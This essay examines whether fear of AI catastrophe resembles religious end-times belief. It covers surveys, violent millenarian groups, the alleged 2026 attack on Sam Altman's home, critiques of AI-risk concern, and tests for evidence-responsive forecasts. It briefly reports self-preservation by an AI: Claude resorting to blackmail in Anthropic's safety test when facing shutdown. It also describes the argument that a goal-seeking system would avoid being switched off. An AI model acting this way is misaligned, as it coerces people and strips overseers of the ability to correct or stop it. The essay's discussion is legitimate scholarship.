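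Billet and colleagues found that people who expect the end soon support more action, and the University of California, Irvine, where Billet now works, presents this as a challenge to the idea that believers simply have short time horizons. The finding may be compatible with Barker and Bearce's. Belief in the Second Coming is belief in a divinely caused end, which Billet and colleagues also found went with less support for extreme action. It is a poor measure of how soon people expect the end, because 55 percent of Pew's respondents thought that Jesus would return someday and only 10 percent thought it likely in their lifetime. Barker and Bearce may have found that people who leave the end to God support less action, and attributed this to their expecting a shorter future.

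Outside the United States, the evidence concerns religion in general more than end-times belief. Saunders, Pomati and Pidgeon (2026), in *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, analyzed surveys of about 34,000 people in 28 countries, who rated how bad the effects of climate change would be on a scale from 0 to 10. People who attended religious services more than once a month rated the effects on the world 0.31 points less bad than people who never attended, while people with a doctorate rated them 0.67 points worse than people with only a secondary education. Which religion someone belonged to made no significant difference on average. The United States and Australia had some of the largest gaps between attenders and non-attenders, so findings about American churchgoers may not apply elsewhere.

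Saunders and colleagues did not ask about end-of-world beliefs in their survey, and they describe earlier evidence on such beliefs as mixed. They cite young American evangelicals who saw the apocalypse as a renewal and mostly held pro-environmental views, but also American research in which people who believed in an interventionist God were less concerned about the climate and saw policy as less urgent. The second finding fits the results on divine cause fairly well.

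Belief in an afterlife may also help explain why people who welcome the end are more tolerant of risk. The psychologist Uri Lifshin, quoted by PsyPost, reasoned that people who believe in literal immortality should feel less threatened by news of the world's end. In his first study, participants who believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to end-of-world scenarios.

### Waiting, preparing and campaigning

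People can tell a researcher they would support spending a tenth of GDP without giving anything up, and their actions can be quite different from their answers. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) discusses an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near. Eight percent expected it that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. Few of them seem to have visited their loved ones for the last time or taken out large loans they would never have to repay. The essay concludes that they did not really believe it.

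Some people who say the world is about to end but carry on as usual probably don't believe it. But a person who thinks the end is fixed, and that something better will follow, has little reason to do anything unusual beforehand, and a devout one might hesitate to cheat a bank by taking out a loan they don't expect to repay. Waiting quietly is compatible with sincere belief and is probably the most common response.

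Preparing is rarer and takes more commitment. The groups that went into fallout shelters and the families that stored food for Y2K thought they could not stop the disaster but could live through it. Preparation makes much more sense for people who expect AI to bring tyranny or economic collapse than for people who expect it to kill everyone, since there is no obvious shelter from extinction.

To campaign, people must believe that catastrophe can be averted (conditional apocalypticism), or at least hope to help build the good age (postmillennialism). Many American postmillennialists in the nineteenth century campaigned against slavery and alcohol in that hope. People who lobby for AI regulation because they fear extinction are trying to avert a catastrophe. Many more people share some of that fear. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents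 were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Safety standards are a much milder measure than martial law, and supporting them doesn't require any view about the end of the world.

### When groups turn violent

Violence is the rarest response. If Pew's estimate of 39 percent is right, about 100 million American adults think they are living in the end times, and nearly all of them are peaceful. So the belief alone is almost useless for predicting who will attack someone.

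Catherine Wessinger's *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000) compares groups that ended in bloodshed. She pays as much attention to how outsiders treated a group as to what its members believed. Her key idea is the "ultimate concern", the goal that matters most to believers, such as salvation. A group becomes dangerous when its members think this goal is about to fail and refuse to give it up. She distinguishes three patterns, which can overlap:

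- Outsiders attack a group because they think it is dangerous. In 1993 US federal agents raided the Branch Davidians, a breakaway Adventist group near Waco, Texas, and after a 51-day siege more than 70 people died in a fire.
- A fragile group, under pressure from its own failures and from opponents, uses violence to protect its goal. More than 900 people died at Jonestown in Guyana in 1978, most of them by poison.
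- A revolutionary movement believes that it must overthrow the existing order, as the Taiping rebels did in nineteenth-century China.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese movement led by Shoko Asahara, was fragile in this sense. Asahara at first taught that enough spiritually advanced followers could prevent a world war. The group missed its recruitment targets, and in 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament and all lost. He increasingly taught that Armageddon was unavoidable and that only members would survive it. Members had already secretly murdered a lawyer who opposed the group, along with his wife and baby son. In March 1995, as police prepared to raid its buildings, members released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

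Aum's belief changed from conditional to fixed as the violence grew. This one case can't show whether the change in doctrine caused the violence, because the group was also hiding murders, manufacturing weapons and expecting arrest. At Waco, officials' fear of a group contributed to the disaster. Treating everyone who expects an AI catastrophe as a potential attacker could repeat that mistake.

### Violence and the fear of AI

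Since 2025, the Associated Press and other news organizations have linked two deaths to the Zizians, a small group whose members came partly from San Francisco Bay Area circles concerned with AI risk. On January 17, 2025, an attacker stabbed a landlord to death in Vallejo, California. California prosecutors allege that the killer wanted to stop the landlord from testifying about an earlier attack. Three days later, a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout after a traffic stop in Vermont. Prosecutors charged people associated with the group in both cases. Neither account includes fear of AI as a motive, so the connection to AI lies in the members' background.

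Fear of AI is much closer to the alleged motive in the other case. Prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, traveled from Texas to San Francisco in April 2026 to kill the chief executive of a major AI company, and threw a Molotov cocktail at the executive's home. He then allegedly went to the company's headquarters, hit its glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The executive was Sam Altman of OpenAI. The firebomb caused a small fire at the driveway gate and injured nobody.

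Police say Moreno-Gama was carrying a document called "Your Last Warning", which argued for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. The document discussed "our impending extinction", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). It ended with a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should take this as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself".

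If the document is genuine, its author expected a catastrophe but thought people could still prevent it, since a last warning would be pointless if the end were fixed. The document mentions the divine too briefly to show a system of religious belief. Wessinger's patterns do not help much here because they describe groups, and prosecutors have described one man who asked others to join him.

The defense instead attributes the attack to a mental health crisis. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), public defender Diamond Ward said Moreno-Gama had a history of autism and mental illness, and called the case "a property crime at best". His parents said he had never been arrested before and they had been trying to get him treatment. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that the evidence showed an intent to murder, and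 pointed to his writings about his hatred of AI and of Altman.

Both sides could be partly right, because psychotic delusions often draw on whatever a person has been reading and worrying about. Someone in that state might have fixed on another threat if AI had not been in the news. The extinction argument could also have given him a reason and a target he would otherwise have lacked. The published evidence can't settle this.

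US Attorney Craig Missakian promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama was trying to change public policy or coerce officials. Bloomberg Government left out that condition and reported that prosecutors were already treating it as domestic terrorism.

Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the court heard on July 8 that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment in place of prosecution. Ward told reporters that he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack, but that the defense was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. At that point no court had ruled on whether he carried out the attack or whether a belief about the end of humanity caused it.

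## The argument that concern about AI risk is itself millenarian

Critics were comparing the AI safety movement to a cult well before the attack on Altman's home. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called people who fear extinction from AI "true believers" and discussed them alongside Californian cults such as Heaven's Gate and the Peoples Temple, the group that ended at Jonestown.

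People who make this charge usually treat four arguments as one: that fear of AI resembles end-times religion, that it descends from that religion, that it serves somebody's interests, and that every past prediction of the end has failed. Each argument needs a separate answer, because a person can accept any one and reject the rest.

### Resemblance

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, offers the most careful comparison. He sets popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec beside ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and Revelation, and finds three features in both:

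- Alienation. The ancient writers thought that evil forces ruled the present world and made good people suffer. Kurzweil and Moravec feel confined by bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die.
- A new world. The ancient writers expected God to found a kingdom free of evil. Kurzweil and Moravec expect a virtual world in which minds live as software.
- Transformed bodies. Believers would receive glorified, angelic bodies to live in the kingdom. Kurzweil and Moravec expect people to copy their minds into machines, and think that enough computing power could even "resurrect" the dead as simulations.

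Both groups also believed that the change was close and that nothing could stop it, either because God had planned it or because evolution was leading to it. Kurzweil hardly disputes the similarity, and when AP (2025) asked whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes.

Geraci reports that the writers he studied, including Kurzweil and Moravec, look forward to the change they predict and regard it as both inevitable and morally good. A researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone expects no virtual paradise or new body, and is usually trying to prevent that outcome. Geraci's work is therefore good evidence about hopes for AI but only weak evidence about fears of it.

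Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, tries to cover the fears. Thelot argues that most millenarian stories pass through six stages, and that the AI story does too. The table adds two columns for comparison. One is for a person who expects AI to cause extinction. The other is for a danger that turned out to be real, the damage to the ozone layer from CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

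| Stage | Thelot's AI story | Someone who expects extinction | The ozone layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed world | Weak bodies, limited minds | Companies race ahead without safeguards | Industry releases harmful gases |
| Prophecy | AI will free people from their bodies | AI will kill everyone | Chemists warn in 1974 that CFCs will destroy ozone |
| Tribulation | Job losses and upheaval | Perhaps the same | A hole opens over Antarctica |
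| Threat to survival | A superintelligence with the wrong goals | The same | More ultraviolet light, which harms people and crops |
| Rescue | Researchers give the AI the right goals | None, unless people act | Governments agree in 1987 to phase out the gases |
| Utopia | Abundance and digital immortality | None | None, though the ozone slowly recovers |

Thelot's AI story fits all six stages by combining one group's hopes with another's fears. The ozone warning fits five of them, and the chemists were right. Thelot concludes that the likeness makes AI warnings less important for policy and more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". This doesn't follow, because nearly any serious warning will include a bad situation, a prediction and a call for rescue. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid, and a warning about a real asteroid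 would still call for action even though it fits the same plot.

The resemblance is stronger for people who think AI will either destroy humanity or perfect it. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and probably the best-known advocate of the extinction argument. In this view, a superintelligence exterminates humanity by default, but creates a permanent utopia if researchers get its goals exactly right the first time. This belief includes all six of Thelot's stages, with AI researchers as the saviors.

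Some ideas from LessWrong resemble religion even more closely. In 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it, a threat much like hell. The idea badly frightened some readers, and Yudkowsky banned discussion of it. But the argument that AI may be hard to control doesn't depend on Roko's idea.

Comparisons with religion also become too easy when the criteria are loose. Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, argue that AI leaders draw their power from an unspoken cultural memory of the Hebrew prophets, who spoke of doom and rescue in times of crisis. One of their examples is Altman's remark in a 2022 interview that language models would soon seriously challenge Google's search engine. They concede that this may sound commonplace but reply that the speaker is what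 matters. They also class the historian Yuval Noah Harari as a prophet, although he denies being one, because the prophet Amos denied it too. If claiming the title and refusing it both count as evidence, it is hard to see how any prominent person who talks about the future would not qualify.

Their comparison is more useful when they write that a prophet's presence in the Hebrew Bible was a reason for hope, because it meant that people might still avert the disaster. In that respect, a typical warning about AI is closer to Jeremiah than to Pensiero.

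### Descent

A historian can argue that today's ideas about AI come from Christian ones, which is a stronger claim than that the two resemble each other, since a resemblance could be a coincidence. If so, people with a different religious inheritance would see the same technology differently, and Geraci's evidence from Japan supports this. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes held rituals for them and workers brought flowers. The engineer Minoru Asada explained that people in Japan think of everything as having a soul, so a machine can be a friend or partner. If Western authors dream of escaping their bodies and Japanese authors mostly don't, the dream probably comes partly from Christianity.

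Thomas Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, finds religious precursors for the fears about AI as well. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham tried to work out what God could do if nothing limited his power, and imagined an agent that could manipulate any matter or mind and was not bound by human ideas of virtue. They also distinguished how God had chosen to act from the far larger range of ways he could have acted. Moynihan compares this to the modern distinction between an aligned AI, whose goals match human ones, and an unaligned AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment describes much the same kind of agent, a superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and uses up the Earth and everyone on it.

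Two German philosophers have already argued over whether religious origins discredit an idea. In 1949 Karl Löwith claimed that the modern belief in progress was the Christian expectation of the end in secular form. On his account, modern people who said they relied on reason alone had no right to a central idea that came from faith.

Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that belief in progress arose because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. As medieval people stopped feeling that God controlled every event from outside, they began to see history as something they made themselves, through their own discoveries and inventions. Christianity had taught them to ask where history was going, and when its answer failed, they turned to the idea of progress for one. They then asked too much of that idea, for example by expecting it to reveal history's final purpose, and Blumenberg blamed Christianity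 for raising the expectation.

On Blumenberg's view, people can inherit a question from religion and still find a sound answer to it. For example, Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in a single dense state, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle distrusted the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. In the 1960s astronomers detected radiation left over from the early universe, and most accepted that Lemaître had been right.

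The descent of AI fears from religious belief would be a serious problem if religious habit were the only reason anyone feared AI. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) passes on a quick test: replace the word "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" and see whether the meaning changes. In many sentences about a coming paradise, it doesn't. It does change in the argument that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. That argument doesn't assume unlimited power and would apply to a fairly ordinary machine.

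Moynihan also thinks that fearing extinction differs in kind from expecting an apocalypse. In an apocalypse, God completes the moral order of the universe by judging the wicked, rewarding the faithful and showing what history was for. Extinction, which Moynihan calls "the ending of sense", would end that order, because the only creatures known to care about right and wrong would disappear while the physical universe carried on.

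Moynihan, who was a visiting researcher at a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk (risks to humanity's survival), concedes that ideas about such risks are "treacherously well-shaped" to fill the gap that religion left. He suspects that he gave in to the temptation to use them that way at the end of his 2020 book on extinction. He sees the religious distortion most clearly in the hope that an aligned AI would settle every moral question, so people should build it quickly and fix its answers in place forever. Someone with that hope might accept almost any danger, or any concentration of power, to achieve it. The Christian ancestry of these ideas is therefore a fairly good reason to scrutinize proposed responses to AI risk, though a poor reason to dismiss the risk itself.

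### Who benefits

Andreessen explains the fear of AI with a story that economists tell about Prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out smaller competitors. He is also suspicious of researchers whose salaries depend on AI seeming dangerous.

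Grba, a harsh critic of the AI industry, agrees with Andreessen about the executives. He observes that leading companies warn about the dangers of very capable AI and then suggest that only firms with strong internal controls should be licensed to build it. He thinks engineers who call their own product potentially catastrophic should first have to justify making it. Tegmark told AP that the four big American AI chiefs resemble prophets with rival gospels, each insisting that the technology is too dangerous to trust to anyone else.

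The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good) and longtermism (giving great weight to the far future). In a 2024 paper they traced the group to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that promises of paradise and warnings of doom both help to justify the race to build ever more general AI, and draw attention away from people whom existing systems harm. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Silicon Valley's visions of superintelligence and space colonies rest on weak science and make very rich men's ambitions look noble.

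The seven ideologies share members, funders and some ideas. But the acronym groups people who want to stop the development of advanced AI with people who want to build it as fast as possible, so membership in the group can't show which of them is right.

Syed Mustafa Ali, a computing lecturer at Britain's Open University, extends the criticism to race. In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (2019), he uses "the world" to mean the global order that European conquest began to create in 1492, and "White Crisis" to mean white people's anxiety when others contest their dominance of it. He suggests that talk of existential risk may be a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving that dominance, and he faults Geraci for leaving race out of his account. Ali's strongest evidence is that most of the people involved are white, male and Western. This is a good reason to ask whose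 interests their plans reflect, but it is far from showing a strategy, and an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people Ali is worried about.

Some of the plans do need that scrutiny. Grba describes a paper in which Bostrom considers how to stop individuals from using a future technology to destroy civilization. One protection is a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that every citizen would have to wear. Literal readers of Revelation 13, who already worry about Tegmark's security bracelet, would immediately see it as the mark of the beast. Whatever Bostrom's motives were, the tag would be dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian government.

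Grba also objects that longtermists often rely on expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If they count everyone who might ever live, a minute chance of protecting the future can outweigh almost any sacrifice today, and nobody knows the probabilities involved. The objection is strong, but concern about AI doesn't require such a calculation. With about 8 billion people alive, a ten percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 800 million lives, without counting future people. The ten percent figure may be badly wrong, but we can't determine that from the motives of the people who believe it.

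People on every side also have possible motives for their claims. Geraci told AP that Altman has a financial incentive to say that human-level AI is "right around the corner", which is a reason to promote hope as well as fear. Andreessen's firm invests in AI and gains if governments leave it alone. Andreessen himself writes that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives".

A speaker's interests help us judge how far to trust them. A company's warning about its rivals deserves less weight than a warning that goes against the speaker's own interests. Hinton began his public warnings after leaving Google, and Coxon gave up a career at leading AI companies. Fame can also be a reward, so these choices are only modest evidence of sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong.

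### The record of failed predictions

The track record of earlier fears is the part of the charge most relevant to how likely a catastrophe is. In the Palladium essay, Landau-Taylor describes a series of fears that began after the First World War, when many people expected industrial weapons to end civilization. The public later feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming. He finds a common pattern in which experts describe something that would be catastrophic if it went far enough, popularizers lose the caveats, and most people lose interest after twenty or thirty years. He thinks the weak step is always the leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", but that people should still judge each forecast on its technical merits.

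Thelot points to a longer record, a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for an apocalypse.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the rule estimates the chance of it happening next time as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The added numbers keep the estimate above zero even if it has never happened. The table applies the rule to three groups of past cases.

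| Past cases | Number | Came true | Estimate for the next one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates on the Wikipedia list | 200 | 0 | 1/202, or 0.5% |
| Landau-Taylor's seven fears about technology | 7 | 0 | 1/9, or 11% |
| Earlier arrivals of machines smarter than people | 0 | 0 | 1/2, or 50% |

The estimate rises from half a percent to 11 percent when the comparison changes from all predicted apocalypses to modern fears about technology. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. With no past cases, the rule gives 50 percent only because it starts by assuming that both outcomes are equally likely, so nobody should treat that figure as a forecast. With seven cases, that assumption still strongly affects the estimate.

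Neither of the first two classes matches AI very well. Most of the older dates came from scripture or private revelation, so they are weak evidence about forecasts from other sources. Landau-Taylor's seven are closer, but they include global warming, which is still under way, so it is too early to count every forecast about it as a failure.

The record is more useful for judging how strongly an expert alarm should count as evidence. Suppose a reader named Nadia has studied the technical arguments and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent. She then learns that many experts are alarmed. She assumes that experts would raise an alarm in 90 percent of cases where a danger was real and 10 percent of cases where it wasn't. In 1,000 cases with a 2 percent chance of danger, 20 dangers would be real, and experts would raise an alarm about 18 of them. They would also raise 98 false alarms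 in the other 980 cases. Since 18 of the 116 alarms would be about real dangers, her estimate rises to about 16 percent.

Nadia then reads Landau-Taylor and decides that false alarms are far more common than she thought, occurring in 60 percent of harmless cases. There are now 588 false alarms and still 18 real ones, so her estimate falls to 3 percent.

That is a large drop, but the record of failed predictions can't lower her estimate below the 2 percent she started with unless experts are more likely to raise an alarm when there is no danger than when there is. The failed predictions weaken the evidence from other people's alarm but not the technical arguments, so someone who finds those arguments strong has much less reason to change their mind.

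The philosopher Neil Levy recommends a partial discount of roughly this kind in the Uehiro Oxford Institute essay. He thinks some suspicion is fair because people are fascinated by stories about the end of the world. But he would also look at how many real experts accept a forecast and whether they act as if they believe it. Relatively few experts accepted the zoologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s, whereas climate scientists show every sign of meaning what they say. In 2024 Levy thought it was probably too soon to judge the experts who fear AI.

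A list of failed predictions can also include warnings that helped prevent the disaster. Pollution did not make the Earth uninhabitable, and Landau-Taylor explains that wealthy countries mandated better filters and waste treatment in the 1970s. Public alarm probably helped bring about those rules. As with Y2K, the absence of a disaster doesn't by itself show whether the warning was foolish or useful.

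Some forecasts were partly right, and some disasters came close. In notes on Andreessen's essay, which cites an archive of past panics about technology, the humanities scholar Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the archive. The interwar writers who expected air forces to bomb cities were right about that, though wrong that it would end civilization. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A nuclear war that night might not have killed everyone, but a list of failed apocalypses leaves out near misses like this one.

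Nobody would survive to record that a prediction of extinction had come true. Imagine 1,000 planets that each face ten dangers in turn, each with a 10 percent chance of killing everybody. About 349 planets would survive all ten, because 0.9^10 is about 0.349. Historians on every surviving planet would look back on ten false alarms and no correct ones, just as they would if the dangers had been imaginary.

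Humanity's survival may still be some evidence that these dangers were imaginary. Suppose someone at first thought the dangers were equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that humanity had a 35 percent chance of surviving them if they were real and was certain to survive if they were imaginary. Given that humanity survived, that person could lower the probability that the dangers were real from 50 percent to about 26 percent. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may count their own survival as evidence in this way. Smaller disasters avoid the problem because they leave witnesses. If modern technology had often come close to killing everyone, it would probably also have caused some disasters that killed a tenth or a third of humanity, and it has caused none. This is some reassurance about existing technologies, but less about one with abilities that no earlier technology had.

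The history of AI shows the danger of relying too much on past failed predictions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was wrong, and similar forecasts kept failing for decades. But someone who concluded from this in 2010 that computers would never hold a fluent conversation would have been mistaken.

### The same charge against the optimists

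People who want faster AI development are among the most eager to call their opponents a cult, but their own hopes are at least as open to the charge. In the essay that compares AI safety to a cult, Andreessen promises every child a tutor with infinite patience, compassion and knowledge. He expects AI to make it possible to cure all diseases and travel between the stars, and calls developing it a moral obligation. Later in the essay, he insists that AI is only math and code, no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Jacobs complains in the margin that Andreessen changes his description of AI every couple of pages.

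Andreessen's future is earthly, collective and close to total, which gives it three of Cohn's five features, while a forecast of extinction contains no salvation. Geraci drew his parallels from optimistic books. Moynihan compares the most extreme accelerationists, who say they would welcome a superintelligence even if it replaced humanity, to the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who believed they could become divine by throwing off moral restraint. He also suspects that some of these accelerationists mainly want attention. Andreessen is much less extreme, since he expects people to own and control AI.

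The optimists' record is no better. Simon's forecast was hopeful, as were many other AI forecasts that missed their dates. If past failures count against people who say AI will soon be dangerous, they also count against people who say it will soon cure every disease.

Andreessen's best challenge to the people he calls Baptists is to ask what testable hypothesis they have and what would prove it false, a question that doesn't depend on comparing them to a cult. His own claim that AI can't want to harm anyone, because it isn't alive and has no goals, needs the same test. In Anthropic's safety test, Claude resorted to blackmail when it faced being shut down. Whether or not Claude wanted anything, its behavior casts doubt on the claim that a machine has to be alive to act against people.

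## Tests that separate apocalyptic movements from evidence-responsive risk assessment

Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis applies to anyone who predicts that the world is about to change completely, whether through Christ's return or through a machine. Scholars of end-time movements have suggested what to look for in such predictions, though one of them, the political theorist Ben Jones, warns that these judgments easily go wrong. His *Apocalypse without God* (2022) revives a complaint that Judith Shklar and Hans Blumenberg made more than half a century ago, that "secular apocalyptic" is a vague label which people too often use to attack others. Jones would keep the label for thinkers who refer explicitly to religious apocalyptic texts, figures or ideas. By that rule it clearly fits Thiel but not a researcher who worries that a machine will resist shutdown.

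Jones's rule guards well against imagined resemblances, but it sorts people by what they cite rather than by how they respond to evidence. Someone who has never opened a Bible could still cling to a failed prediction. A belief is evidence-responsive if its holders state in advance what would change it, and change it when that happens.

### Where the questions come from

Two of the questions come from Cohn's five features. The believers he describes expect the faithful to be saved as a group, so we can ask whether a forecast includes a group that will be saved. They also expect a supernatural agent to save them, so we can ask whether ordinary people could change the outcome. Imminence is less useful because hurricane warnings also describe imminent events.

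Hughes (2008), a director of the World Transhumanist Association, wrote *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* as an insider. Nick Bostrom, one of the founders of the study of AI risk, co-edited the book it appeared in, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and so helped publish an argument that his own field was prone to millennial thinking. Hughes starts from research showing that people's cultural outlook affects how risky they think ordinary dangers such as handguns and nuclear power are. When the whole species is at stake, he argues, a deeper set of biases takes over, which comes from the old expectation that a perfect world will replace this one. He finds that expectation in Chinese peasants who followed men claiming to be the coming Buddha, and in revolutionary socialism and fascism. It can make people overestimate or underestimate a danger, and become fatalistic about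 reducing it.

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, drew four faults to avoid from the essay. They appear in Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*:

- utopian optimism, or expecting wonders without weighing the risks
- apocalyptic pessimism, or giving up on the present world
- fatalist passivity, or treating a foretold disaster as inevitable
- exclusive messianism, or leaving the work of salvation to a chosen few

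Cannon applied the list to his own church. He suggested that Mormons read the darker prophecies as warnings, meant to make people work to prevent what they describe. A believer can therefore correct for fatalism without giving up prophecy.

Stephen O'Leary, a scholar of communication, asked instead why such claims persuade people in *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994). Berger, in *Ends and Means*, explains that O'Leary wanted scholars to stop treating believers as irrational and study their claims as arguments. O'Leary found that the arguments center on evil, time and authority. A preacher has to explain what is wrong with the world, when it will end, and how he knows. O'Leary also borrowed the plots of tragedy and comedy from the theater. As Reilly (2001) summarizes them in *The Long View*, guilty characters in a tragedy proceed to an inevitable catastrophe, while mistaken characters in a comedy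 learn better and the story ends well.

O'Leary's three headings, evil, time and authority, are too common to identify an apocalyptic movement. *Apocalyptic argumentation*, a journal article, finds all three in the arguments of both Donald Trump and ISIS, but a sound report on flood defenses would also contain a harm, a deadline and an expert. The headings become useful when we ask what kind of deadline an argument sets and whether outsiders can check the expert's claims.

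Berger complains that O'Leary ignores desire. Miller wrote about Christ's appearance in the clouds with something close to ecstasy, and Berger thinks a theory of the apocalypse has to explain why people long for it. This is a fair criticism, and wanting a prediction to come true is a good reason for others to distrust it. But longing is hard to judge from outside, so the following questions are about things that people say and do in public:

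1. Can people still avert the end, or is it fixed?
2. Does the forecast promise to save a particular group?
3. Does its authority come from a revelation, or from an argument that an outsider can check?
4. Have the people who hold it said in advance what result would count against it?
5. When results arrive, do their beliefs move?
6. Can members disagree in public without punishment?

These questions should be applied to individuals and their claims, because judging whole camps can group together people who disagree. In a review of academic papers on AI and extinction, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) trace Elon Musk, Thiel, Andreessen, Altman and Bostrom to the "Longtermist movement", and say that Thiel and Andreessen helped to bring fears of AI catastrophe into the center of American policy. But Andreessen wrote an essay against those fears, and Thiel associates them with the Antichrist.

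### Signs, causes and checkable arguments

In a 1983 essay, Michael Barkun described a secular apocalypticism that had grown up beside the Protestant kind. Pielke applies the essay to climate change in *The New Apocalypticism*. Religious readers tend to treat events as signs of a plan, while secular readers treat them as causes, which people can in principle remove. Wojcik (2011), in *Avertive Apocalypticism*, gives the example of Jonathan Schell, who described the end of civilization in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) to argue for nuclear disarmament. Dispensationalists think such efforts are hopeless and often regard them as a heretical denial of God's plan.

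Most people who campaign on AI risk resemble Schell, but a person's answer to the first question can change over time. Berger notes that Miller's prophecies were most popular among people who had worked for the abolition of slavery and for temperance, and who had come to think that the evils of American society were too deep for reform. Something similar may have happened to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In April 2022, after his research institute had given up on its main technical program, he announced a strategy of "death with dignity" in a LessWrong post. He wrote that humanity was so unlikely to survive that people should think of their work as earning a more dignified failure. The despair in the post is close to that of the disappointed reformers, although he had not concluded that action was useless, since a year later he was calling for an international halt to the training of large AI models.

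Drift can also go the other way. Hal Lindsey, whose book *The Late Great Planet Earth* made him the best-known American prophecy writer of the 1970s, at first gave readers little to do about the coming end. During Ronald Reagan's presidency, with his side in power, Lindsey kept the same prophecy but, according to Reilly, began to suggest that conservatives could keep America out of the Antichrist's hands until the rapture.

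People who believe they can avert disaster can therefore still judge evidence badly. The Aetherius Society, a UFO religion that Wojcik describes, stores prayer in "Spiritual Energy Batteries" and releases it to prevent catastrophes. Its members claim to have helped end the Cold War and to have stopped an earthquake that would have put California under the Pacific. They count every disaster that doesn't happen as a success. If the 2030s pass safely, AI campaigners will be tempted to do the same, and they will need evidence that their work made the difference, such as the repaired code that Y2K programmers could show.

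People who expect only that AI will kill everyone don't believe any group will be saved. But the hope that AI will bring a utopia if a few researchers get its goals right is close to Cannon's exclusive messianism.

The best evidence about authority comes from *Why They Disagree* by Koçak, Puranam and Truong (first published December 2025, revised September 2026). They used several AI models to break down interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast into 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind each, then sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. On extinction, they had 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and found that 82 percent of the pairs were contradictory. The figure was 37 percent for jobs and 26 percent for AI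 companionship.

The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do today, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun thinks countermeasures will keep pace, with personal AI assistants filtering out manipulative messages as spam filters do now. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more.

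Neither man asks listeners to accept a vision, so both pass the test about authority, and listeners can look for the weak step in each argument. In Yampolskiy's, it is probably the assumption that any bug would be fatal. Software fails constantly without killing its users, so he needs a further reason to think a superintelligence would allow no second chance. His reason is that nobody recovers from extinction, but that doesn't show that every failure would cause extinction.

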